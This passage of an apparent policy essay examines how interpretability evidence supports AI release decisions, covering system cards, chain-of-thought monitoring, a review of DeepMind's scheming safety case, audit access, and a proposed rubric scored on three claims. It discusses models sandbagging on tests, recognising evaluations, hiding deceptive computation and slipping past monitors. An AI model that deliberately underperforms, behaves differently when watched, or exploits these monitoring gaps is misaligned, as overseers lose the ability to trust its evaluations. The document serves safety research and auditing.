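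In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in November that the risk was still low for the next version. That version's card again includes a section on the model's internals. But Mowshowitz also described the company's risk ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data and then makes an overall judgement. Without a stated rule for combining the evidence, outsiders can't tell what internal findings would have stopped a release.

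OpenAI relied more on what its model writes. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company monitored everything the model did in internal use, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The model also had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. A chain-of-thought monitor reads only text, so it can miss whatever the model computes without writing down. In September 2026 the company revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to state that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It asked readers to weigh the results together with the remaining failures, the signs of test awareness and the limits of its monitoring.

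OpenAI also used probes when measuring dangerous capabilities. If a model refuses a dangerous question, its score may understate what it knows. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it uses probes to identify refusals and counts them as correct answers, which gives a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. If these probes read activations, interpretability plays a modest supporting role here. A probe that mistakes a wrong answer for a refusal makes the model look more dangerous than it is, while one that misses a refusal makes it look safer.

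### Where internal evidence enters a safety case

A system card reports many results but often doesn't explain how they support the release decision. A safety case states that reasoning in a structured argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports each claim.

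Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur build a weapon, because the model failed a set of tests. The argument also depends on the claim that the model didn't deliberately underperform, which internal evidence could help support. For example, the developer might suppress the model's representation of being tested and find that its scores don't rise. That result supports the claim only if the suppressed direction represents test awareness, the model remains competent under suppression, and no other representation serves the same function. Reviewers use the term "defeater" for a reason that a step like this might fail. A written safety case makes it easier to list the defeaters and see which remain unanswered.

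Developers have considered giving interpretability a larger role. In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for more capable future models, including one based on interpretability. Lee and colleagues include "mechanistic" evidence among seven families of evidence, alongside tests, expert judgement, formal proofs and data from real use. But they also write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms. Its inclusion in their classification therefore doesn't show that anyone can yet supply mechanistic evidence at the strength a safety case needs.

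Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that developers under time pressure, helped by AI that writes fluent documents, could produce a safety case that nobody properly understands. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason from it, make predictions with it, challenge it and revise it. They also want decision-makers to list what they don't understand and whether it matters.

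Barrett and colleagues also ask whether each simplification in the argument is "true enough" for the decision. This question suits interpretability because nearly all interpretability explanations are simplifications. A replacement model that often disagrees with the original may be true enough to suggest an experiment, but not to support a claim that the original contains no deceptive computation. They tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone.

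### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming is one of the few that outsiders have reviewed in detail (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, April 2026). DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and the stealth of a highly skilled human. It uses behavioural tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cites the safety case.

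Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. They had little contact with the company. It clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers worked mostly from published documents and did not have the company's detailed risk analysis, if there was one. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that the group would not settle too soon on one view. The team then checked the logic of every step, worked out for itself how harm might occur, and wrote three counter-arguments.

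One finding concerned the argument's first step, that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of a software error. Neither case involved concealment, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls. Better tests of stealth can't repair the argument if its first step is wrong.

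For each claim, two of the reviewers asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They also considered whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model had clearly done badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to deployment. They rated the evidence as moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks, and as weak support for the broad claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Their ratings for situational awareness followed the same pattern.

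An example with invented numbers shows why the ratings differ. Suppose a model without the ability would fail the tests 95% of the time. A model that could do these tasks reliably might fail 20% of the time, so failure is almost five times as likely if the narrow claim is true as if it is false. A model with enough stealth to be dangerous in deployment might fail 60% of the time, because the tasks were too narrow or because it was holding back, so failure is about 1.6 times as likely if the broad claim is true as if it is false. The reviewers chose not to publish such numbers because the estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found the estimation exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

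Reviewers could weigh interpretability evidence by the error rates of the tool that produced it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden deceptive behaviour, and an interpretability tool finds none. If the tool misses 80% of such behaviours and gives false alarms on 5% of honest models, the chance falls only to 8.6%. If it misses 10%, with the same false alarm rate, the chance falls to 1.2%. Auditing games with planted behaviours can give a first estimate of these rates, though natural behaviours may be harder to find.

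The reviewers' three considerations also apply to the evidence on Sonnet 4.5. A feature for suspicious content is an imperfect measure of test awareness. Suppressing it had an effect in some tests but not others, and the link to ordinary behaviour was weak. The evidence supports the claim that certain directions influenced the model in certain tests better than it supports a general account of how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

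The reviewers doubted that behavioural tests alone could ever justify such a high-stakes decision, which is also a reason to want internal evidence. But they made a similar objection to any case based only on examining the product. In aviation and nuclear power, regulators also expect evidence about how an organisation works, such as who checks its changes and how it responds to faults. Interpretability examines the product too, so adding it would not meet this objection.

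### What an audit of an internal claim would need

The reviewers could find serious problems by reading because much of the safety case consisted of argument. An internal claim consists mostly of measurements that only the developer can make. As *EvalSafetyGap* puts it, a system card may be authoritative about the procedure a developer followed without being independent evidence of how its model compares with others. To check the claim about Sonnet 4.5, auditors would need:

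| What auditors need | What it would let them check |
|---|---|
| A way to run the model with altered activations | Whether the effect survives more random controls and other strengths |
| The earlier version of the model and the sparse autoencoder | Whether the chosen features grew as reported, and whether another autoencoder finds similar ones |
| All prompts and responses, including discarded ones | Whether removing garbled responses changed the result |
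| The code and the classifiers that judged responses | What counted as a misaligned action or a mention of a test |
| Time | Whether the claim holds on tests that the auditors write themselves |
| Freedom to publish | Whether outsiders learn of an unfavourable result |

A developer could run auditors' code on its own computers and return the results without handing over the weights, as long as the auditors choose the prompts and interventions. Recorded activations would be enough to check a probe, but not to repeat the suppression experiments. The honeypots need particular attention because they closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used in training. Testing new scenarios would show whether the findings depend on that resemblance.

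One round of reviewing Google DeepMind's case took four person-months and included no new experiments on the model. A company that plans to release a model within weeks would have to involve auditors during training or accept a narrower audit.

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case recommend that a company at least disclose that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted outsiders where possible. They would give outsiders more access for higher-stakes decisions. To judge the stakes, they borrowed from a standard for cars, which considers how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to the danger, and how well they could control it. They rated the stakes in this case as high, partly because "internal deployment" might mean use throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

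METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR's tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were consistent with the company's assessment of how much these models speed up AI research. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. The agreement follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

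An agreement to hire an auditor does not determine what the auditor may examine. A company could meet the deadline with an audit of its procedures alone, without anyone outside the company running the model with altered activations. The European Commission has stronger powers under the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to a report that month in The Next Web. To check an internal claim, its evaluators would need the same materials as a private auditor and enough interpretability expertise to use them.

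## A graded rubric applied to three claims

Auditors with full access to a model would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Each grading proposal published so far covers part of that decision. The rubric below combines these proposals with Sandia's four levels and with experimental findings on each kind of test. The rubric is new, and nobody has yet used it for a release.

| Element | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
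|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and scope | Names a concept and a component, but not the inputs or the strength of the claim | Names the model, the component, the kind of input and the strength of the claim | Also fixes the model version, inputs and measure so precisely that some result would refute the claim | Also lists the assumptions and the rival explanations still open, and includes a prediction registered before the test |
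| Reproduction of behaviour | Selected examples | One average score on inputs like those used to develop the explanation | Several measures, a stated baseline and the spread across inputs | Also compares intermediate steps, and gives a separate score for the inputs that matter most to the decision |
| Intervention tests | None | One kind of intervention, with random controls | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity, with random controls and more than one kind of replacement | Also tests combinations of components, and a registered prediction that depends on the proposed operation |
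| Input coverage | A few inputs or a single template | New inputs of the same kind | Independent draws from a stated population, plus a separate score for a different kind of input | Every input in the scope, or enough to bound the failure rate as tightly as the decision needs, for each high-risk topic |
| Adversarial stress tests | No search for failures | The researchers searched for failures themselves and described how | Other people searched, with a stated budget and definition of failure | Outsiders with full access searched and found a stated share of planted failures, or a proof or exhaustive test leaves none to find |
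| Known-answer checks | The method has passed none | It has passed one, on a network with a planted mechanism or with nothing to find | It has passed both kinds, with known rates of misses and false alarms | It has passed blind tests on copies of the model under study, with mechanisms planted in several ways |
| Replication and audit | Nobody has repeated the work | The same team repeated it with new seeds or samples, or outsiders reran the code | A separate team repeated the main result on new data | Outside auditors with full access ran tests of their own choosing, and someone compared a method that rests on different assumptions |

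Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it, except that a proof or an exhaustive test can replace sampling and searching. Assessors count everything published about a claim, including later work by its critics, so the scores apply to the claim rather than the original paper.

A claim gets a level only if it meets every requirement for that level. Mechanistic Validity has the same rule for its tiers, whereas Oberkampf and colleagues allow fractional scores. Whole levels are cruder but leave less to dispute, and an assessor can describe partial progress in words.

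As at Sandia, a level records how thoroughly people have tested a claim, not how well it did. Assessors write the main result beside each level so the decision maker can judge whether that result is good enough. Known-answer checks are an exception. Their level also depends on the result, because if a method fails them, there is little reason to trust its other results. Sandia makes a similar exception for numerical error.

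### Where the seven elements come from

The levels for the statement address the overstated wording that Joshi and colleagues found in many papers. When coding claims, they treated "may encode" as the same claim as "encodes", but made with less confidence. Assessors can do the same, so that a team can't avoid a test by adding "may".

Single scores for how well an explanation reproduces a model's behaviour have misled people in several ways. The loss recovered depends on the baseline, and averages hide rare failures. Palumbo and colleagues compared two explanations of a network and found that the one that better predicted its answers gave a worse description of its neurons. Level 3 therefore requires a comparison of intermediate steps.

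The levels for interventions broadly follow the order of the tiers in Mechanistic Validity. The idea of testing combinations of components comes from the name-picking circuit, where backup heads take over when researchers remove the main ones.

The clearest evidence on input coverage comes from Google's probes for cyberattack requests, some of which worked on short prompts but failed on long ones. Even the improved probes remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them, so adversarial testing needs a separate element in the rubric.

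The rubric has a known-answer element because, in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the method that best matched GPT-2 small's behaviour did worse than random scores at finding a planted circuit. Level 3 requires mechanisms planted in several ways because tools that find one kind often miss another. Replication has its own element because sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features. Its top level also requires a comparison between methods, since two teams can each find a real pattern in the same kind of network and still disagree about the mechanism.

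Barez and colleagues would also measure whether an explanation helps people predict or repair a model. The rubric leaves this out because people can find a true explanation too complicated to use or be persuaded by a false one. A developer whose staff will act on an explanation should test its usefulness separately.

### Rules for using the scores

Assessors publish all seven scores and never an average. Suppose a claim scores 3 on everything except input coverage, where it scores 0. Its average is 2.6, even though nobody knows whether it holds beyond a single template. Publishing only the minimum is no better, because this claim would get the same 0 as one with no evidence.

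Separate groups score the evidence and set the requirements, each without knowing the other's numbers, so that neither can adjust its own to match.

Two of the scores depend on the known-answer checks, so assessors score those first:

reproduction of behaviour ≤ known-answer checks + 2

intervention tests ≤ known-answer checks + 2

This copies Sandia's cap on validation. A wrong explanation can still score well on reproduction and interventions, so those scores deserve less credit when nobody has shown that the method can tell a right explanation from a wrong one. But an intervention on the real network is direct evidence about that network no matter how researchers found the component, which is an argument for a loose cap.

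| Known-answer score | Highest score under a two-level cap | Highest score under a one-level cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 or 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two-level cap limits a claim only when its method has passed no checks, whereas a one-level cap would also limit claims whose method has passed one check.

When a developer retrains the model, scores lapse until someone reruns the tests, because further training often degrades probes that worked before. The statement, however, keeps its level once it names the new version. Known-answer checks also keep their scores up to level 2, because retraining doesn't affect a method's results on other networks, but level 3 requires copies of the current model. Storing a model's weights less precisely did much less damage in Duan's experiments, so a quick rerun of the main tests may be enough after that kind of change.

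### Levels required for each use

The required levels depend on what happens if the claim is wrong:

| Element | Research lead | Supporting evidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and scope | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reproduction of behaviour | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intervention tests | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Input coverage | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Adversarial stress tests | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Known-answer checks | 0 | 2 | 3 |
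| Replication and audit | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The levels for a research lead are meant for findings that another team will spend months on. A team that wants to follow up its own probe with an intervention next week doesn't need a grade. Supporting evidence needs only level 1 for adversarial tests because the behavioural tests beside it should include their own attacks, and because outside searches are expensive. When a claim is the main evidence for a release, no other evidence would reveal a mistake in it, so every element needs level 3.

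All 21 of these numbers, the number of levels and the size of the caps are judgements, because nobody has data linking any level to a rate of error. Neither cap changes whether a claim meets any of these three sets of requirements. Supporting and main evidence need at least a 2 for known-answer checks, and neither cap has any effect at that level or above. A research lead needs only a 1 for the capped elements. The caps would matter to an organisation that set different requirements, and they affect how large a gap looks.

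### Scoring the modular addition account

Nanda and colleagues give an exact formula, five frequencies and a finite set of inputs, so it is easy to name a result that would refute them. Their statement scores 2 rather than 3 because they registered no prediction. A stricter assessor might give it a 1, because they claim in their abstract to "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. Yip and colleagues object that Nanda and colleagues described the MLP's inputs and outputs but not how the MLP turns one into the other.

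The claim also has to name the architecture. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks trained on the same task switch abruptly between two algorithms as their width and attention strength vary. In both, each number becomes a point on a circle. The "clock" algorithm, the one Nanda and colleagues describe, multiplies the points' coordinates to add their angles. The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points first. If they lie on opposite sides of the circle, the average is the centre, which points in no direction. For inputs a and b and frequency k, the score of a possible answer c is then roughly

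|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where p is the number the network divides by. The first factor, absent from the clock algorithm, is close to zero for pairs on opposite sides. Yip and colleagues found that pizza networks compensate by also using frequencies twice as high, which makes their outputs resemble those of a clock network. Someone who compared only outputs could therefore name the wrong algorithm.

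*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both kinds of network carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* goes further, arguing that such networks reach the same solution across architectures and seeds. These two papers can be consistent with the earlier ones if they describe the computation in less detail. Both algorithms fit the claim that a network combines waves, but only one fits the claim that it multiplies them, so an assessor has to know which claim they are grading.

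Reproduction of behaviour scores 3. The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and Palumbo and colleagues compared the intermediate steps. Another assessor might give a 2 because the exact internal values matched poorly. Interventions score 2. The team removed the key directions, separately tested keeping only those directions, and used the other 51 frequencies as controls, but it had no other task on which to test specificity and no registered prediction.

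Coverage scores 3 because the team tested every pair left out of training. With the 433 neurons replaced by their formulas, the average loss on those 8,938 pairs was 0.000000248, for a total of about 0.0022. Even if all of that loss came from one pair, the network would still give its correct answer a probability of 99.8%. An attacker therefore couldn't find a failure among these pairs, so the adversarial element also scores 3. An assessor who requires that someone actually tried to refute the account would score that element 0.

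Known-answer checks score 1. Nanda and colleagues applied their measures throughout training and found that while the network was still memorising, it did not use the frequencies it later relied on. In effect, they tried the method on a network with nothing to find. They didn't design this as a control, and their main experiments include no planted algorithm, so a 0 is also defensible. A 0 would lower reproduction to 2 under the two-level cap, or both capped elements to 1 under a one-level cap.

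Replication scores 3 because outsiders ran their own tests and the analysis of the weights agrees with the interventions. A stricter assessor might give a 2 because Palumbo and colleagues took the explanation's steps from the original study.

### Scoring the name-picking circuit

Wang and colleagues specify the model, the sentences, the heads and the measure, so their statement scores a 2. Assessors have already disagreed about whether it is open to refutation. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the circuit gives it an "implicit pass", but Lin and Liu recorded no test that could have refuted it.

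Reproduction also scores 2, because later teams used several measures and reported the spread. The results are much less impressive than a 2 suggests. According to the *Case Study*, the original score of 87% falls below 50% under some of the methods Miller and colleagues tried and exceeds 100% under others.

Interventions score only 1. Researchers have tested necessity and sufficiency against random controls, but the *Case Study* reports no test of whether removing the circuit harms other tasks, such as making verbs agree with subjects. Its table of three circuits and four tasks has 11 of 12 cells empty. The remaining cell wrongly reports an 87% drop in performance from removing the circuit, which is actually the percentage the circuit recovers on its own. Removing the circuit makes the wrong name more likely than the right one. An assessor who gave weight to evidence of necessity and sufficiency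 from many methods might give a 2.

Coverage scores 1 because more sentences from the same few templates count only as new inputs of the same kind. Adversarial tests score 1 because Wang and colleagues searched for their own circuit's failures and published them. Some assessors would give a 2 because other teams later retested the circuit, though those retests were not searches for failures with a stated budget.

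The claim scores 0 on known-answer checks. Nobody has tried the team's hand-guided procedure on a planted circuit, and the closest automatic method did worse than random in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. A related method did well on other planted circuits, so a 1 is possible. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers have also used the name-picking circuit as the right answer when testing automatic methods. Those tests can't count towards this score because they assume that the circuit is correct.

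Replication scores 2. An assessor could argue for a 3 because several teams have retested the circuit with full access, but a comparison with a method that doesn't rely on interventions is missing. The *Case Study* says that nobody has reported a systematic comparison, yet elsewhere it estimates an overlap of about 0.61 between the components that weight analysis selects and those that patching selects.

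### Scoring the test-awareness representation

Anthropic named the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the directions it suppressed, but none of those directions represents exactly "this is a test". If suppressing one had done nothing, the model could still have represented that information in another direction. It is therefore hard to say what result would refute the claim, so the statement scores 1.

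Reproduction scores 0 under the rule on retraining because the only test of whether the features predict misbehaviour used an earlier version of the model. An assessor who accepted that version as close enough would give a 1. Repeating the test on the final version would be difficult, since that version never misbehaved on the honeypots without suppression. It would be more practical to check whether the features predict which responses mention a test.

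Interventions score 1 because suppression changed the model's behaviour more than ten random features did. The directions taken from pairs of prompts had no controls of matching strength, so they would score 0 on their own. Coverage scores 1 because the team used several kinds of scenario, but wrote them itself instead of sampling from a stated population. Adversarial tests and known-answer checks score 0 because the company reports no search for cases where the representation fails and no trial on a model with planted test awareness. Replication scores 1 for the repeat in longer conversations, but would score 0 if an assessor regarded those as part of the original experiment.

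### Gaps and disagreements

In the next table, brackets show the range of scores that careful assessors could plausibly give. These ranges are estimates, because the claims have not yet been scored independently by several people.

| Element | Modular addition | Name-picking circuit | Test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and scope | 2 (1–2) | 2 (1–2) | 1 |
| Reproduction of behaviour | 3 (2–3) | 2 | 0 (0–1) |
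| Intervention tests | 2 | 1 (1–2) | 1 (0–1) |
| Input coverage | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial stress tests | 3 (0–3) | 1 (1–2) | 0 |
| Known-answer checks | 1 (0–1) | 0 (0–1) | 0 |
| Replication and audit | 3 (2–3) | 2 (2–3) | 1 (0–1) |

The two-level cap changes none of the main scores. A one-level cap would lower the reproduction score from 3 to 2 for modular addition and from 2 to 1 for the name-picking circuit.

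| Claim | Gaps as a research lead | Gaps as supporting evidence | Gaps as main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | None | Known answers 1 | Statement 1, interventions 1, known answers 2 |
| Name-picking circuit | None | Interventions 1, coverage 1, known answers 2 | Known answers 3; interventions, coverage and adversarial tests 2; the rest 1 |
| Test awareness | Reproduction 1 | Reproduction and known answers 2; the rest 1 | Reproduction, adversarial tests and known answers 3; the rest 2 |

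Assessors could differ on 13 of the 21 scores. Even if they always chose the most generous score, none of the three claims would qualify as supporting evidence. Modular addition would still lack a planted mechanism, and the name-picking circuit would still fall short on coverage and known answers. Generous scoring would change the result only for test awareness, which would then qualify as a research lead.

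Anthropic nevertheless used the test-awareness evidence when it released Sonnet 4.5, partly as a warning about the model's good test results. A mistaken warning usually just leads to some unnecessary testing, so it only needs to meet the requirements for a research lead. But the company's favourable comparison with earlier models reassures people, and a mistake in it could make them less careful, so it should meet the requirements for supporting evidence.

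### Objections to grading claims

Many researchers would say that standards are premature. Lan and colleagues, who want auditing guidelines, acknowledge that good experimental practice is still not clearly defined and that a new field benefits from free exploration. They believe that researchers now have enough experience to start, provided that the guidelines are minimal and open to revision. The rubric limits the harm from premature standards by requiring little of research leads and by naming kinds of test instead of particular metrics. Lan and colleagues also warn against trusting any audit system before people have tried and refined it, and this rubric is no exception. A developer could begin by publishing scores without basing any decisions on them.

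Others doubt that anyone needs to grade explanations. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since argued for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a measurable task that matters for safety and use whatever method works best. For example, if a probe catches 95% of cyberattack requests, a developer may not care how the model represents them. Barez and colleagues list the pragmatic approach among six orientations in the field and contrast it with the ambition to understand a network completely.

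That is right for many tools, and the rubric can accommodate it. The claim is then only that the probe detects a certain kind of request, so intervention tests matter less and an organisation could require a lower level for them. Coverage and adversarial tests still matter just as much. The pragmatic approach is weakest for claims of absence. When a monitor misses an attack, someone may eventually notice, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a model has no hidden goal may get no feedback until the model causes harm.

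Any published checklist also tempts people to do the least that earns a score. Mechanistic Validity claims that nobody can game its framework, because more evidence of one kind can't make up for missing evidence of another, but this prevents only one form of gaming. A team could still plant a mechanism that is easy to find, hire lenient searchers, or narrow its claim to 1,000 prompts and test them all. Narrowing a claim is legitimate, but the decision maker then has to check that its scope includes the inputs the release depends on. If it doesn't, even a row of 3s is irrelevant to the decision. Weak tests are harder to guard against, but it helps to publish the evidence beside each score and have outsiders choose the planted mechanisms.

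The thresholds are arbitrary, as Barez and colleagues admit of their own. If every requirement above 0 for supporting evidence were one level lower, modular addition would qualify, the name-picking circuit would fall short only on known answers, and test awareness would fall short on known answers and reproduction. The three claims would stay in the same order, but the verdict on modular addition would change. Medicine's GRADE system, which dates from 2004, faces a similar problem. It sorts evidence into four grades, and assessors can lower a grade for stated reasons such as inconsistent results or publication bias. The boundaries are still arbitrary, but stating the reasons lets a reader disagree with one step without rejecting the whole assessment.

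The top levels may also be out of reach for large models. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* page grades 13 published claims, and the only two in its top tier concern toy models. But He and colleagues showed that some of level 3 is attainable for language models by registering narrow claims and certifying nearly all of them. A developer may never reach level 3 for broad claims, such as the absence of deceptive computation. Lowering the top level would only hide this, and the developer would do better to base the release on other evidence, such as safeguards that work even if the model is deceptive.

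### Measuring agreement and predictive value

The rubric is useful only if different people give similar scores. Mechanistic Validity's pages suggest such agreement will be hard to reach. *Verdicts* lists two circuits, one for comparing years and one that suppresses copying, as "mechanistically supported", but *Case Studies* places both one tier lower. The circuit for Python documentation is "underdetermined" on one page and "causally suggestive" on the other. The framework's *Case Study* of modular addition says the account leaves no variance unexplained, although Nanda and colleagues report that it explains 95% of the variance in the output scores and that 79 neurons did not closely fit the formula.

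To measure agreement, several assessors could score the same 30 or 40 claims from identical files of evidence, without consulting one another. Because the levels have an order, a disagreement between 0 and 3 should count for more than one between 1 and 2. A weighted version of kappa does this:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two assessors score ten claims on one element. They agree on six, differ by one level on three and by two levels on one. The average squared difference is (3 × 1 + 1 × 4)/10, or 0.7. If chance would give 2.0, weighted kappa is 1 − 0.7/2.0, or 0.65. The organisers should calculate kappa separately for each element, since assessors may agree closely on replication but very little on the statement. Elements with low agreement need clearer descriptions.

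Agreement among assessors doesn't show that their scores are right. Joshi and colleagues make this point about the language models that coded their claims. The models had probably all learned from the same interpretability papers, so their agreement measured only consistency. Human assessors who trained in the same few laboratories could also share a mistake, so some assessors should come from fields such as statistics or safety engineering.

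Checking whether the scores have predictive value requires later results to compare them with. Assessors could score a set of claims now, and other researchers, without seeing the scores, could then test each claim on new inputs, new training seeds or the model's next version. If the scores are useful, high-scoring claims should fail less often. Suppose the true failure rates are 20% for high-scoring claims and 50% for low-scoring ones. Researchers would need about 40 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 80 claims is a large project, but many of them could be about small models.

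Testing the rubric on planted mechanisms would give an answer sooner. One group would build networks with known mechanisms, a second would try to explain them, and assessors would score the explanations before learning which were correct. The organisers could then drop or rewrite any rubric element whose scores were no higher for correct explanations than for wrong ones. Planted mechanisms may be easier to find than natural ones, so elements that passed would still need checking on claims about ordinary models.
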